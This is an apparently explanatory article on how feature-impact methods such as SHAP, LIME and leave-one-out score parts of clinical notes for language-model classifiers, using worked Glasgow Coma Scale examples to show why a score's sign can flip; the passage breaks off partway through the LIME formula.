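# Feature-impact explanations for clinical text classifiers, and why the same value can raise risk in one patient and lower it in another

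## Clinical text classifiers and explanations of single predictions

A clinical text classifier takes text such as an admission note or a discharge summary and returns the probability of an outcome or category, such as death in hospital or a triage level. Most recent ones use language models. A probability alone gives a clinician little to check, so researchers add explanation methods, which divide one patient's prediction among the pieces of that patient's record. Each piece, called a feature, may be a word, a phrase, a field or a whole section. It gets its own impact score, which is positive if the feature raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it.

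Two invented patients in intensive care both have "GCS 8", a measurement of reduced consciousness, in their notes. Patient A is 74, takes a blood thinner and has bled inside the skull after a fall. Patient B is 29 and has taken an overdose of sedatives. The same classifier predicts each patient's risk of death in hospital, and the same explanation method scores the impact of "GCS 8" on each prediction. The score is +1.1 for Patient A, which means the entry raises the predicted risk, and −0.4 for Patient B, which means it lowers the risk. A doctor who looks at both charts will want to know whether this reversed sign reflects a difference between the patients or only the classifier and the way the scores are calculated.

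### The Glasgow Coma Scale

Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett, professors of neurosurgery at the University of Glasgow, introduced the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) in 1974. An examiner scores eye opening, speech and movement separately and adds up the points. *Limitations of the Glasgow Coma Scale* lists the points as follows.

| Points | Eye opening | Verbal response | Motor response |
|---|---|---|---|
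| 6 | – | – | Does what the examiner asks |
| 5 | – | Knows name, place and date | Reaches for the source of pain |
| 4 | Eyes open unprompted | Talks, but is confused | Pulls away from pain |
| 3 | Opens eyes when spoken to | Stray words only | Arms flex abnormally |
| 2 | Opens eyes when in pain | Sounds but no words | Arms extend abnormally |
| 1 | Eyes stay shut | Silent | No movement |

The total runs from 3 to 15, and lower is worse. After a head injury, 13 to 15 counts as mild, 9 to 12 as moderate and 3 to 8 as severe. Patients with the same total can show different signs, since seventeen combinations of the three components add up to 8. A patient who opens her eyes to pain, makes incomprehensible sounds and withdraws from pain scores 8 (written E2 V2 M4). A patient whose eyes are open, who makes no sound and whose arms flex abnormally also scores 8 (E4 V1 M3). Sometimes a component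 has no score. Under the protocol in *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, nurses write "untestable" for the speech of a patient with a breathing tube.

### Three ways to classify with a language model

Research on these classifiers relies heavily on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of hospital record datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get access after training in human research and signing a data use agreement. MIMIC-III, released in 2015, holds records for over 40,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which covers 431,231 hospital stays and 73,181 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019, with dates shifted and names replaced by three underscores. Version 3.0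 of MIMIC-IV extends to 2022 and covers 364,627 patients, according to *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, a study of heart surgery. The free text in MIMIC-IV consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, so researchers who want notes from the first hours of an admission have to use MIMIC-III.

Fine-tuning can turn a language model into a classifier. Researchers usually start with an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) but does not write text. They add a small classification layer and train it, along with some or all of the encoder, on notes from patients whose outcomes are known. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained further on MIMIC notes, to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their dataset had 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes, of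 which about 1,830 belonged to patients who died. ClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so they cut long notes into overlapping chunks and pooled the results.

The encoder can also stay frozen, meaning that the language model's weights never change. The model converts each record into one vector, called an embedding, and a logistic regression learns to predict the outcome from it. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, tested this on 15 prediction tasks drawn from 6,739 Stanford patients. The better of their two main embedding models reached an average AUROC of 0.755. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A specialised model pretrained on 2.57 million patient records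 scored 0.769 on the same tasks. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, built on the approach with newer embeddings. Some groups replace the logistic regression with boosted decision trees. In either case, the classifier's inputs are the unnamed dimensions of an embedding, so explaining a prediction also requires tracing their influence back to words.

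A prompted model needs no training on the outcome. The researcher puts the record and a question into the prompt and takes a probability from the answer. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked about death within 90 days. Their risk score was the probability the model assigned to the answer meaning death, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two permitted answers summed to 1. Demirel and colleagues, who used prompting as a comparison, drew ten answers for each patient and calculated the share that were yes. That estimate moves in steps of ten percentage points, which is coarse for measuring the effect of a single entry.

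None of these designs has made the others obsolete. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared all three on notes from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III admissions. DeepSeek-R1, prompted without examples, predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.908, and GatorTron, a fine-tuned clinical encoder, reached 0.880. For smaller and older language models, fine-tuning generally worked better than prompting or frozen embeddings. Zhan and colleagues found no detectable difference between their prompted model and a logistic regression on embeddings.

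Two cautions from these studies apply to any explanation. Zhu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.979 for in-hospital death from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, but staff write those summaries after the outcome, and the researchers call the task document classification. An explanation of such a prediction may point to phrases that nobody could have written before the outcome was known. The wording of a prompt also matters a good deal. Zhan and colleagues tested two prompts, both without examples, on the same patients. The share predicted to die was 69% with one wording and 36% with the other, while 16% actually died.

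### Writing a record as text

Much of what a hospital knows about a patient sits in tables. Serialisation turns such structured data into sentences or labelled lines that a language model can process. Patient A's record might come out like this:

```
Age: 74 | Sex: female | Heart rate: 96 bpm | Blood pressure: 138/80 mmHg
Glasgow Coma Scale: 8 (E2 V2 M4)
Note: Fall at home, takes warfarin. CT shows subdural haematoma.
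```

Clinical text classifiers have no standard input format. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, placed labelled values before the clinical note and fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. For predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-III, the combined input gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the notes alone and 0.89 for the measurements alone. One of their sample records lists a GCS total of 11 four times in the labelled lines and once in the note, where its components (E3 V3 M5) also appear. A single clinical fact can therefore appear in several places in the input, and an explanation method may split its score among them.

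Other serialisations add judgement to the number. Hegselmann and colleagues tagged vital signs and laboratory values as low, normal or high. Cui, Swingle and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings*, wrote a worst GCS of 3 as "Worst Total 3-Deep Coma" and marked every missing entry with a fixed token. Demirel and colleagues had a language model rewrite each record under headings that included main risk factors and protective factors. With only ten labelled patients per class, average AUROC rose from about 0.60 to 0.70, but the words that get impact scores in such a record partly reflect the rewriting model's interpretation of the patient.

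Length limits also affect which text a classifier can use. Between 37% and 66% of discharge summaries in the cohorts of Zhan and colleagues exceeded 3,000 tokens, and the researchers shortened them. An entry in the part that was cut has no influence on the prediction, even if it is prominent in the patient's chart.

Some studies of "clinical text" use no clinical notes. Sun (2026), in *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers*, turned the rows of one public table into sentences and explained the resulting predictions. Results from a single serialised table provide little evidence about how a classifier handles notes written by doctors and nurses.

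### Log-odds, the reference and the patient's chart

Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the way back is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.2. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so contributions can pile up without driving the probability below 0 or above 1. The price is that a score has no fixed worth in percentage points: +1.1 lifts a risk of 10% to 25%, a risk of 50% to 75%, and a risk of 1% only to about 3%. Mu and Chen compute their impact scores on this scale for a technical reason. When a classifier is very confident, the probability hardly moves in response to small changes, and scores computed from it would shrink towards zero.

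Every impact score also depends on the reference, or baseline, which is the input or group of patients with which the method compares the patient. The prediction for the reference is the starting value of the chart. In MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of all hospital stays ended in death, but 11.6% of intensive-care stays did. Suppose a classifier's average predictions match those rates and it gives a patient a risk of 5%. The patient's impact scores sum to +0.9 when measured from the average hospital patient and to −0.9 when measured from the average intensive-care patient.

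The starting value need not be a realistic risk. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, gave serialised MIMIC-IV records to a model that had not been trained on the outcomes. The model ranked patients very well by risk of death in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average predicted risk was 31%, while 2.6% of the patients died. A chart that starts from that average would show a negative total for a patient with a predicted risk of 20%. Lee and colleagues corrected the probabilities by applying a slope and an intercept, fitted on local patients, to the log-odds. If the slope is positive, this kind of correction multiplies all log-odds scores by the same factor and doesn't change their signs.

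A patient-level chart shows the starting value, then one signed bar for each feature, then the final prediction. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed clinicians a version for tabular data made with SHAP, a widely used family of scoring methods. Its bars start from the mean prediction and lead to the patient's own. The table below gives the charts of the two invented patients in log-odds.

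| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 (10%) | −2.2 (10%) |
| GCS 8 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Age (74; 29) | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Diagnosis (bleed; overdose) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Rest of the record | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Final prediction | 0.0 (50%) | −3.3 (3.6%) |

For free text, the chart often colours the words of the note itself. *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* shows an example from BioClinicalBERT, a clinical encoder used to assign patients to grades of fitness for anaesthesia. Red words support a grade, blue words count against it, and a bar above the text runs from the base value to the final probability. The word scores add up in probability, not log-odds. Each grade has its own chart, so a word's colour applies only to that grade. Similarly, when a classifier has two outcomes, such as survival and death, the chart for one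 has the opposite signs to the chart for the other. A sign can be called reversed between two charts only if they share an outcome, a scale and a reference.

### One patient or a whole cohort

The explanations discussed so far each concern one patient's prediction and are called local explanations. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a cohort, most often by ranking features. Cui and colleagues, for example, name early seizures, injury severity, brain surgery and time in intensive care as the main contributors to their predictions of epilepsy in 256 patients with head injuries. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) treats the two levels separately. It scores words within single notes of US veterans, and separately groups the notes of the whole test set into themes.

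Rankings usually ignore the sign of the score. Mu and Chen rank concepts by absolute score to show overall importance, and use the signed score to present the evidence for one prediction. "GCS 8" scores +1.1 for Patient A and −0.4 for Patient B, so its mean absolute score is 0.75 and it may well top the list. A clinician who has seen only that list would probably assume that a GCS of 8 raises the predicted risk in everyone.

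## Choosing what to score: words, phrases, fields or sections

The impact score for "GCS 8" in a patient's chart depends on two decisions made before scoring. The researcher decides what counts as one feature, which could be the number 8, the phrase "GCS 8" or the whole neurological examination. The researcher also decides what replaces the feature in the classifier's input when the scoring method removes it. Both decisions affect the size of the score, and either can change its sign.

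### From word pieces to sections

The table shows what gets a score at each level in one line from an intensive-care note, "GCS 8 (E2 V1 M5), sedated". The word pieces are only an example, because language models split text differently.

| Unit | What gets its own score |
|---|---|
| Word piece | gc / s / 8 / e / 2 / v / 1 / m / 5 / sed / ated, plus the punctuation |
| Word | GCS / 8 / E2 / V1 / M5 / sedated |
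| Phrase | GCS 8 / E2 V1 M5 / sedated |
| Labelled field | The whole line together with its label |
| Section | The neurological examination that contains the line |

Language models process word pieces, so many tools score those pieces first, which can make the results hard to read. BERT, the encoder that ClinicalBERT builds on, cuts "appendicitis" into app, end, ici and tis, an example from *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020). A vocabulary built from medical text splits fewer words. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compared the two vocabularies on a million tokens of hospital notes and research abstracts. About 13% of word occurrences stayed whole under the medical vocabulary but were split under BERT's general one.

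The usual fix is to add up the scores of a word's pieces to get one score per word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), a study of news text, does this with SHAP scores, which leaves the total unchanged. But adding up scores can give a different answer from removing the whole unit. Suppose a note mentions "GCS 8" twice. Deleting either mention alone barely changes the prediction because the other one remains, so both get leave-one-out scores (the change in the prediction when one feature is removed and the rest stay) close to 0. Those scores add up to almost nothing, while deleting both mentions together shows their full effect.

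If each word is scored separately, the score for "8" can't be interpreted on its own, because the digit could be a pain rating, a dose or a number of hours, and only the label next to it shows which. Removing the "8" from the example line also leaves "E2 V1 M5", which adds up to the same total, so the score could be near 0 even if the classifier relies heavily on the GCS. The problem is worse in language models that split numbers into digits, because removing the "1" from "GCS 15" leaves "GCS 5", which changes a fully alert patient into a comatose one. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) describes the same fault with "Age: 50", where masking the "5" leaves an age of 0.

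"No" is just as hard to score alone, since its effect depends on the finding it denies. *Deep EHR* (2018) describes a stroke classifier that predicted a risk of 0.86 for a patient who did not have a stroke. The patient's note contained a long list of denials, including "no transient ischemic attack or stroke symptoms". When the researchers attached a negation tag to the words each "no" applied to, the predicted risk was 0.33, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. A single score for "no" would have to blend its effects when it denies fever, chest pain and stroke symptoms.

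Scoring phrases solves part of this problem. Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026), in *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on notes from routine child health visits at Duke University. They used a version of SHAP that arranges neighbouring word pieces in a tree and masks whole branches together, so each branch is a phrase with its own score. Their top-ranked phrases include "expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech", which a paediatrician can readily understand. These phrases overlap, so their scores should not be added together.

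A classifier can handle a phrase wrongly even when its meaning is clear to a reader. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), the classifier treated "abstinent from alcohol" as a sign of alcohol dependence and did not associate a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C) with a higher risk of death. Phrase-level scores are useful in such cases because they expose the mistake.

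Some facts aren't stated in any single word or phrase. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, looked for reasons to give patients stomach-protecting drugs in 3,695 Chinese progress notes. Their best classifier was a set of boosted decision trees that used weighted counts of words and word pairs. Surgery lasting over three hours counted as a reason. One note gave a start time of 13:00 and an end time of 18:00, but the classifier gave it a probability of 0.040. The relevant fact was the difference between the two times, which no word or word pair expressed. Another note mentioned suspected bleeding around the brain. The classifier gave it 0.990, probably because of the word "bleeding", although the criterion was a history of bleeding in the gut.

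When the record is a list of labelled values, the whole field is the natural unit to score. Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on tables written as text, including 1,025 rows of heart disease data, and scored each field by removing its label and value together. Their method measures how far the predicted probabilities move in either direction, then rescales the scores so that none is negative. The scores therefore cannot show that the same value raises risk in one patient and lowers it in another.

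Scoring whole sections gives the shortest charts. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 943 transcripts of psychosis screening interviews into 15 symptom domains, had a language model summarise each part and trained BERT-type classifiers on the summaries. They showed 28 clinical experts the SHAP results in several forms. On a five-point scale of interpretability, bars for single words averaged 2.18, coloured word pieces 2.50, bars for symptom domains 3.71 and the sentence with the highest SHAP score 4.25. These ratings measure how easy a display is to interpret, not how faithful it is to the classifier. The top-rated sentence came from the summary, so its wording was the language model's and not the patient's.

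Larger units can hide opposing effects. Suppose a field contains "GCS 8", which scores +0.9, and "sedated", which scores −0.7 because the classifier has learned that sedation accounts for part of the low GCS. If the field's score is the sum of its phrases' scores, a chart of phrases shows both effects, but a chart of fields shows only a single bar of +0.2. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which concerns scanned documents, makes the general point that dividing the input differently creates a different explanation problem. Two charts can't show that the sign for "GCS 8" has reversed if one scores the phrase and the other scores the whole field.

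### Making a feature absent

Most scoring methods compare a classifier's predictions with and without a feature, and the classifier needs some input in both cases. The options for "GCS 8 (E2 V1 M5)" lead to different comparisons.

| Method | What the classifier gets | What the patient's entry is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "sedated" | A note that never mentions the GCS |
| Mask token | A placeholder for each missing word, then "sedated" | A note in which the entry is illegible |
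| Neutral value | "GCS 15, sedated" | A fully alert patient |
| "Not recorded" | "GCS not recorded, sedated" | A patient whose GCS nobody wrote down |
| Other patients' values | "GCS 14", then "GCS 6" and so on, with the predictions averaged | The spread of GCS values in a chosen group |

An entry's score can be positive or negative depending on what the entry is compared with, and each score is correct for its own comparison. Suppose a classifier puts a patient's log-odds of death at −1.0. Changing the GCS to 15 lowers them to −2.1, so the entry scores +1.1. Deleting the entry lowers them to −1.6, for a score of +0.6. Replacing it with "not recorded" raises them to −0.7, perhaps because staff at that hospital tend to skip the GCS in their sickest patients, and the score is −0.3.

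A neutral value is the easiest to explain at the bedside, provided the chart shows it. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) fills the gaps in a table with the values of one reference patient. If that patient is 40, a large positive score for "Age = 79" means that being 79 raises the predicted risk of stroke compared with being 40. If the reference patient were 90, the score for 79 might well be negative.

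Other patients' values replace the single reference with a group. SHAP tools usually fill the gaps from a background dataset, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset changes the quantity that the tool estimates. There are also two ways of drawing the values, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes as by far the most common in practice. Let f be the classifier, x_S the features kept from the patient, and X_R the replacements for the rest. The average prediction is then

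marginal: E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws replacements from the whole group, regardless of the rest of the patient's record. It tests the effect of changing the classifier's input, and it can create combinations that rarely occur in real patients, such as a heavily sedated patient with a GCS of 15. The conditional version draws only from patients who match on the remaining features, so for a sedated patient it uses the GCS values of other sedated patients. If 8 is typical among them, the entry may score close to 0, while the marginal version gives it a large positive score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists further variants, including draws from a uniform range of values.

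With free text, a language model can take the place of the matching patients by filling each gap with likely words. The text stays fluent, but *Double Trouble* (2021) found that the model can put back the same words that were removed. In a sentence about hot air balloons, it restored "hot" and "air", so the prediction did not change and both words scored near 0. They still scored near 0 after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. The same problem could affect the example line. A good language model could work out the missing 8 from "E2 V1 M5", and the 8 would then score 0 however much the classifier depended on the GCS.

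### When "not measured" carries information

The words "not recorded" may themselves be evidence about the patient, because doctors order tests when they suspect something. They still seem the most honest way to show a gap. In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) examined how such gaps affected the predictions of ten language models, none of them trained on the task. The models were given laboratory results written as text, without clinical notes, for 5,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and 5,000 from Columbia University Medical Center. They predicted death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days.

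The researchers either left missing tests out or listed each as not measured during the observation window. They also tried both versions with an added instruction to reason about why tests might be missing. For deaths in MIMIC-IV, these changes moved the predictions of Qwen 3 14B by over 16% and those of GPT-OSS 20B by over 11%. GPT-OSS 20B got better at predicting long stays under every change but worse at predicting death. With the instruction, Qwen 3 14B's calibration error, the gap between its predicted risks and the actual rates, rose by more than half.

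An empty entry can count as evidence. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B was given the record of a 42-year-old patient that listed four tests as not measured. Its answer treated the missing lactate as a sign that doctors had not suspected severe sepsis or shock, and the missing blood gases as a sign that the patient was breathing normally. These inferences are medically reasonable, but they make "lactate not measured" a mildly reassuring finding and therefore a poor way to represent having no information.

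The headline shifts combine the effect of the "not measured" lines with that of the instruction to reason about the gaps. In a regression across the models, the instruction significantly worsened calibration for in-hospital deaths (coefficient −0.56), while the lines alone had almost no average effect (−0.04). Larger models seemed to do better, but that trend was not statistically significant. Kobayashi and colleagues computed no impact scores, but their results matter here because a scoring method that writes "not measured" into a record makes the same kind of change.

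### Text unlike any real note

Deletion and masking create a different problem by producing text that no doctor would write and that probably never appeared in the classifier's training data. This can shift the classifier's predictions in one direction, an effect known as missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from brain scans. A classifier correctly detected a tumour, but its prediction switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible.

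This drift can reverse the sign of a small score. Patient B's "GCS 8" scores −0.4, so removing the entry should raise the log-odds by 0.4. If the placeholder lowers the log-odds by 0.5, they fall by 0.1 instead, and the entry scores +0.1. The placeholder may similarly shift the score of every other feature that the method masks.

Training the classifier on altered text as well as intact text can reduce the problem. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested several kinds of replacement on two general text datasets and found that this training made altered inputs much less out-of-distribution. They recommend it for anyone who plans to use deletion or mask tokens. For a prompted model, which gets no such training, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*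 (2024) tried replacement words from an editing model. These kept the text in-distribution for Gemma, an open language model, while masking and erasing often did not.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its outputs, so that predictions on altered inputs match those on intact inputs as closely as possible. The adjustment reduced the bias on medical images, exam questions and tables, often by more than retraining did. The evidence that it also improves LIME and SHAP explanations comes from the brain scans. The scores then describe the adjusted classifier, so a hospital that runs the original would be explaining a slightly different model.

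### LIME on kidney-stone notes

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, looked for these faults in a clinical text classifier. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and fine-tuned ModernBERT to predict whether each stay was longer than the group's median. The classifier used at most the first 1,024 tokens of each summary. They explained its predictions with LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of a note with random words removed.

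In their first test, they took 20 notes and removed the ten words with the highest LIME scores one at a time. Confidence in the original prediction usually dropped sharply after the first word or two and changed little after the third or fourth. It fell more gradually when they removed random words. LIME had therefore found some words that mattered, but most of the ten added little, and a doctor who studied them all would probably read too much into the lower-ranked ones.

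The second test pooled the top ten words from each of 20 notes and charted the 20 most frequent. Numbers, underscores and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" featured prominently. Miok and colleagues conclude that function words often dominate the explanations, but they give no percentage. Their chart also exaggerates the pattern, because "and" is counted in a single bar across all the notes, whereas medical terms differ from patient to patient and are spread over many short bars. After the researchers filtered out function words and symbols, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

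The third test used a short note about an invented 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain. LIME made 500 altered copies of the note, and the classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One copy scored 0.778 even though it had lost most of its grammar, the word "chest" and the mention of shortness of breath. Some of the high-scoring copies contained only ten tokens.

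All 500 copies come from one note, so the 17.2% can't serve as an estimate for clinical notes in general. The note was also an odd choice, because it describes a heart patient and the classifier was trained on people admitted with kidney stones. The paper does not give the probability for the intact note, so it is unclear whether the broken copies scored higher or lower than the original. High confidence on a fragment is not always a mistake, since the copy that scored 0.778 still contained "diabetes", "chronic disease" and "nitroglycerin", which together suggest a sick patient.

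A sample of 20 notes can likewise show that a fault occurs, but it gives little information about how often. Even if all 20 notes had behaved identically, up to 14% of similar notes could still behave differently, at the usual 95% confidence level. Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's weaknesses, but they did not measure it by running LIME repeatedly on the same note.

### Scoring only medical terms

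Three of the same researchers tested a remedy on the same 467 summaries in *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025), restricting LIME to selected terms in each note. One program picked up to 512 key phrases, based on how central their words were in a network of neighbouring words. A second program added medical entities, such as drug names. LIME then removed only these terms, which kept the altered copies closer to normal text.

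To test fidelity, the researchers took 20 notes of patients whose long stays the classifier had predicted correctly and removed the top-scoring terms step by step. They measured the area under the curve of the remaining probability, where a lower area means that the explanation found more influential terms. The restricted version scored 0.668 and ordinary LIME 0.742, but the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. The restricted version probably scored lower because it estimates fewer scores from the same kind of randomly altered copies of a note, so each estimate is less noisy.

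In the clinician ratings, three specialists compared short summaries of reasoning that a language model wrote for ten patients, with or without the key terms in its prompt. They did not see any LIME charts. Summaries written with the key terms averaged 3.15 out of 5, and those without averaged 2.58. Most of that gap came from one specialist, whose averages were 3.00 and 1.55. The other two together averaged 3.22 and 3.09, and one of them slightly preferred the version without key terms.

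The main objection to the remedy is that a filter can hide what the classifier uses. Words outside the selected set never change, so they can't receive a score, and the chart will contain only medical terms even if the prediction rests on something else, as it probably sometimes does. The underscores that LIME picked out in the kidney-stone notes only mark removed names. Mu and Chen examined the inside of ClinicalBERT and found components that respond to removed names and note layout. They also found that a "soft" abdomen, a normal finding, pushed predictions towards death. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, a study of messages to a crisis line for young people, negation and references to oneself were among the signs of suicidal thoughts. A filter that dropped "no" and "I" would have removed real evidence. The key-phrase program in *TT-XAI*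 has a minimum word length of three, which appears to rule out both "no" and the "8" in "GCS 8".

The objection is much weaker if the text is filtered before it reaches the classifier. Miok and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT on the key phrases alone, and with a limit of 512 tokens its accuracy was 74%, compared with 64% for the original text. The discarded words never reached this classifier, so an explanation based on the key phrases leaves out nothing it used, although the classifier may have lost useful context.

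If the classifier uses the full note, the chart can include one extra bar for all the text outside the selected terms. A long bar would show the doctor that the medical terms account for only part of the prediction. But computing it requires removing most of the note at once, which leaves text even less like anything the classifier was trained on.

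## Computing the impact scores

Once a researcher has chosen the features and their replacements, a scoring method turns the classifier's predictions into one number per feature. Five common methods are leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods can give the same feature opposite signs even when the classifier, patient, features and replacements are the same, and this can happen in a classifier with only two features.

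This invented classifier uses two entries in an intensive-care note. G is 1 if the note has "GCS 8" and 0 if it has "GCS 15". S is 1 if the note has "sedated" and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds of death are

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2G + 0.9S − 1.5GS

The last term is an interaction, which lowers the log-odds by 1.5 only when both entries are present. A real classifier could plausibly learn something similar, because sedatives lower the GCS of patients whose brains are uninjured. The four possible notes get these predictions:

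| Note | G | S | Log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GCS 15" | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| "GCS 8" | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| "GCS 15, sedated" | 0 | 1 | −1.1 | 25% |
| "GCS 8, sedated" | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | 20% |

The patient's note contains "GCS 8, sedated", and the reference is "GCS 15" with no sedation. The patient's log-odds are 0.6 higher than the reference's, so the impact scores for GCS and sedation must add up to +0.6.

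### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, is the simplest method and needs only one subtraction per feature:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its reference value)

Here f is the classifier's log-odds and x is the patient's record. The two scores are

GCS 8: −1.4 − (−1.1) = −0.3

sedated: −1.4 − (−0.8) = −0.6

Both entries get negative scores (1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6), even though the patient's predicted risk is higher than the reference. Each score includes the entry's own effect plus the whole interaction, so their sum counts the −1.5 twice and comes to −0.9 instead of +0.6.

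The method needs one run for the full record and one for each feature, or 401 runs for a note of 400 words. Its main weakness is that it tests each feature only against an otherwise complete record, so repeated entries can score close to 0.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players. The calculation starts from the reference and adds the patient's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Two features have only two orders:

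| Order | Change from "GCS 8" | Change from "sedated" |
|---|---|---|
| GCS first | −0.8 − (−2.0) = +1.2 | −1.4 − (−0.8) = −0.6 |
| Sedated first | −1.4 − (−1.1) = −0.3 | −1.1 − (−2.0) = +0.9 |
| Average | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Each score is the entry's own effect plus half of the interaction: 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45 for the GCS and 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 for sedation. The scores add up to 0.6, as they should.

For n features, let v(T) be the prediction when only the features in the set T have the patient's values. The general formula is

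score of feature i = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i added) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets 0, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

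The main weakness of the exact calculation is that it needs a prediction for every combination of features. With n features, that means 2^n predictions, or more than a million for twenty features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, puts the practical limit at about twenty features.

Software therefore estimates the average from a sample of orders. If it draws them at random, the typical error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. A small sample can give a score the wrong sign. With four random orders of the two entries, there is a 1 in 16 chance that sedation comes first in all four, which gives the GCS a score of −0.3.

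For text, SHAP software often uses a partition method, the tree-based version that Shu and colleagues applied to child health notes. It splits the note into two branches and scores them as two features, which takes four runs of the model. It then splits each branch in two, scores the halves with the other branch present and then absent, and averages the results. If this continues down to single word pieces, the scores still add up to the total. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces, so 400 pieces need about 160,000 runs. The software usually stops long before that and divides the score of an unsplit branch equally among its pieces. A filler word can then get the same score as the "sedated" next to it. The tree also limits which combinations the software tests. If "GCS 8" and "sedated" are in different halves of the note, the software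 scores "GCS 8" with "sedated" present only when everything else in the "sedated" half is present too.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, proposed two other shortcuts. L-Shapley tests only combinations of words within k positions of the word it scores, and C-Shapley tests only unbroken sequences of words within that window. For 400 words and k = 2, L-Shapley needs 6,400 model evaluations. The number C-Shapley needs grows with k² times the number of words, so it needs fewer than L-Shapley when the window is wide. In their example, a film review, the effect of "not" depends on the nearby words "heartwarming" and "entertaining". They prove that the error is small if distant words add little information once the nearby words are known.

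Clinical notes can easily break that assumption, because a drug chart may be many lines away from the neurological examination. If "sedated" lies outside the window around "GCS 8", L-Shapley never tests the two entries together. In the example, "GCS 8" would get the full +1.2 and "sedated" +0.9, for a total of 2.1.

### LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the note, as in the kidney-stone tests. Copies closer to the original note get more weight, and the coefficients of the linear model are the impact scores. In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

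Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

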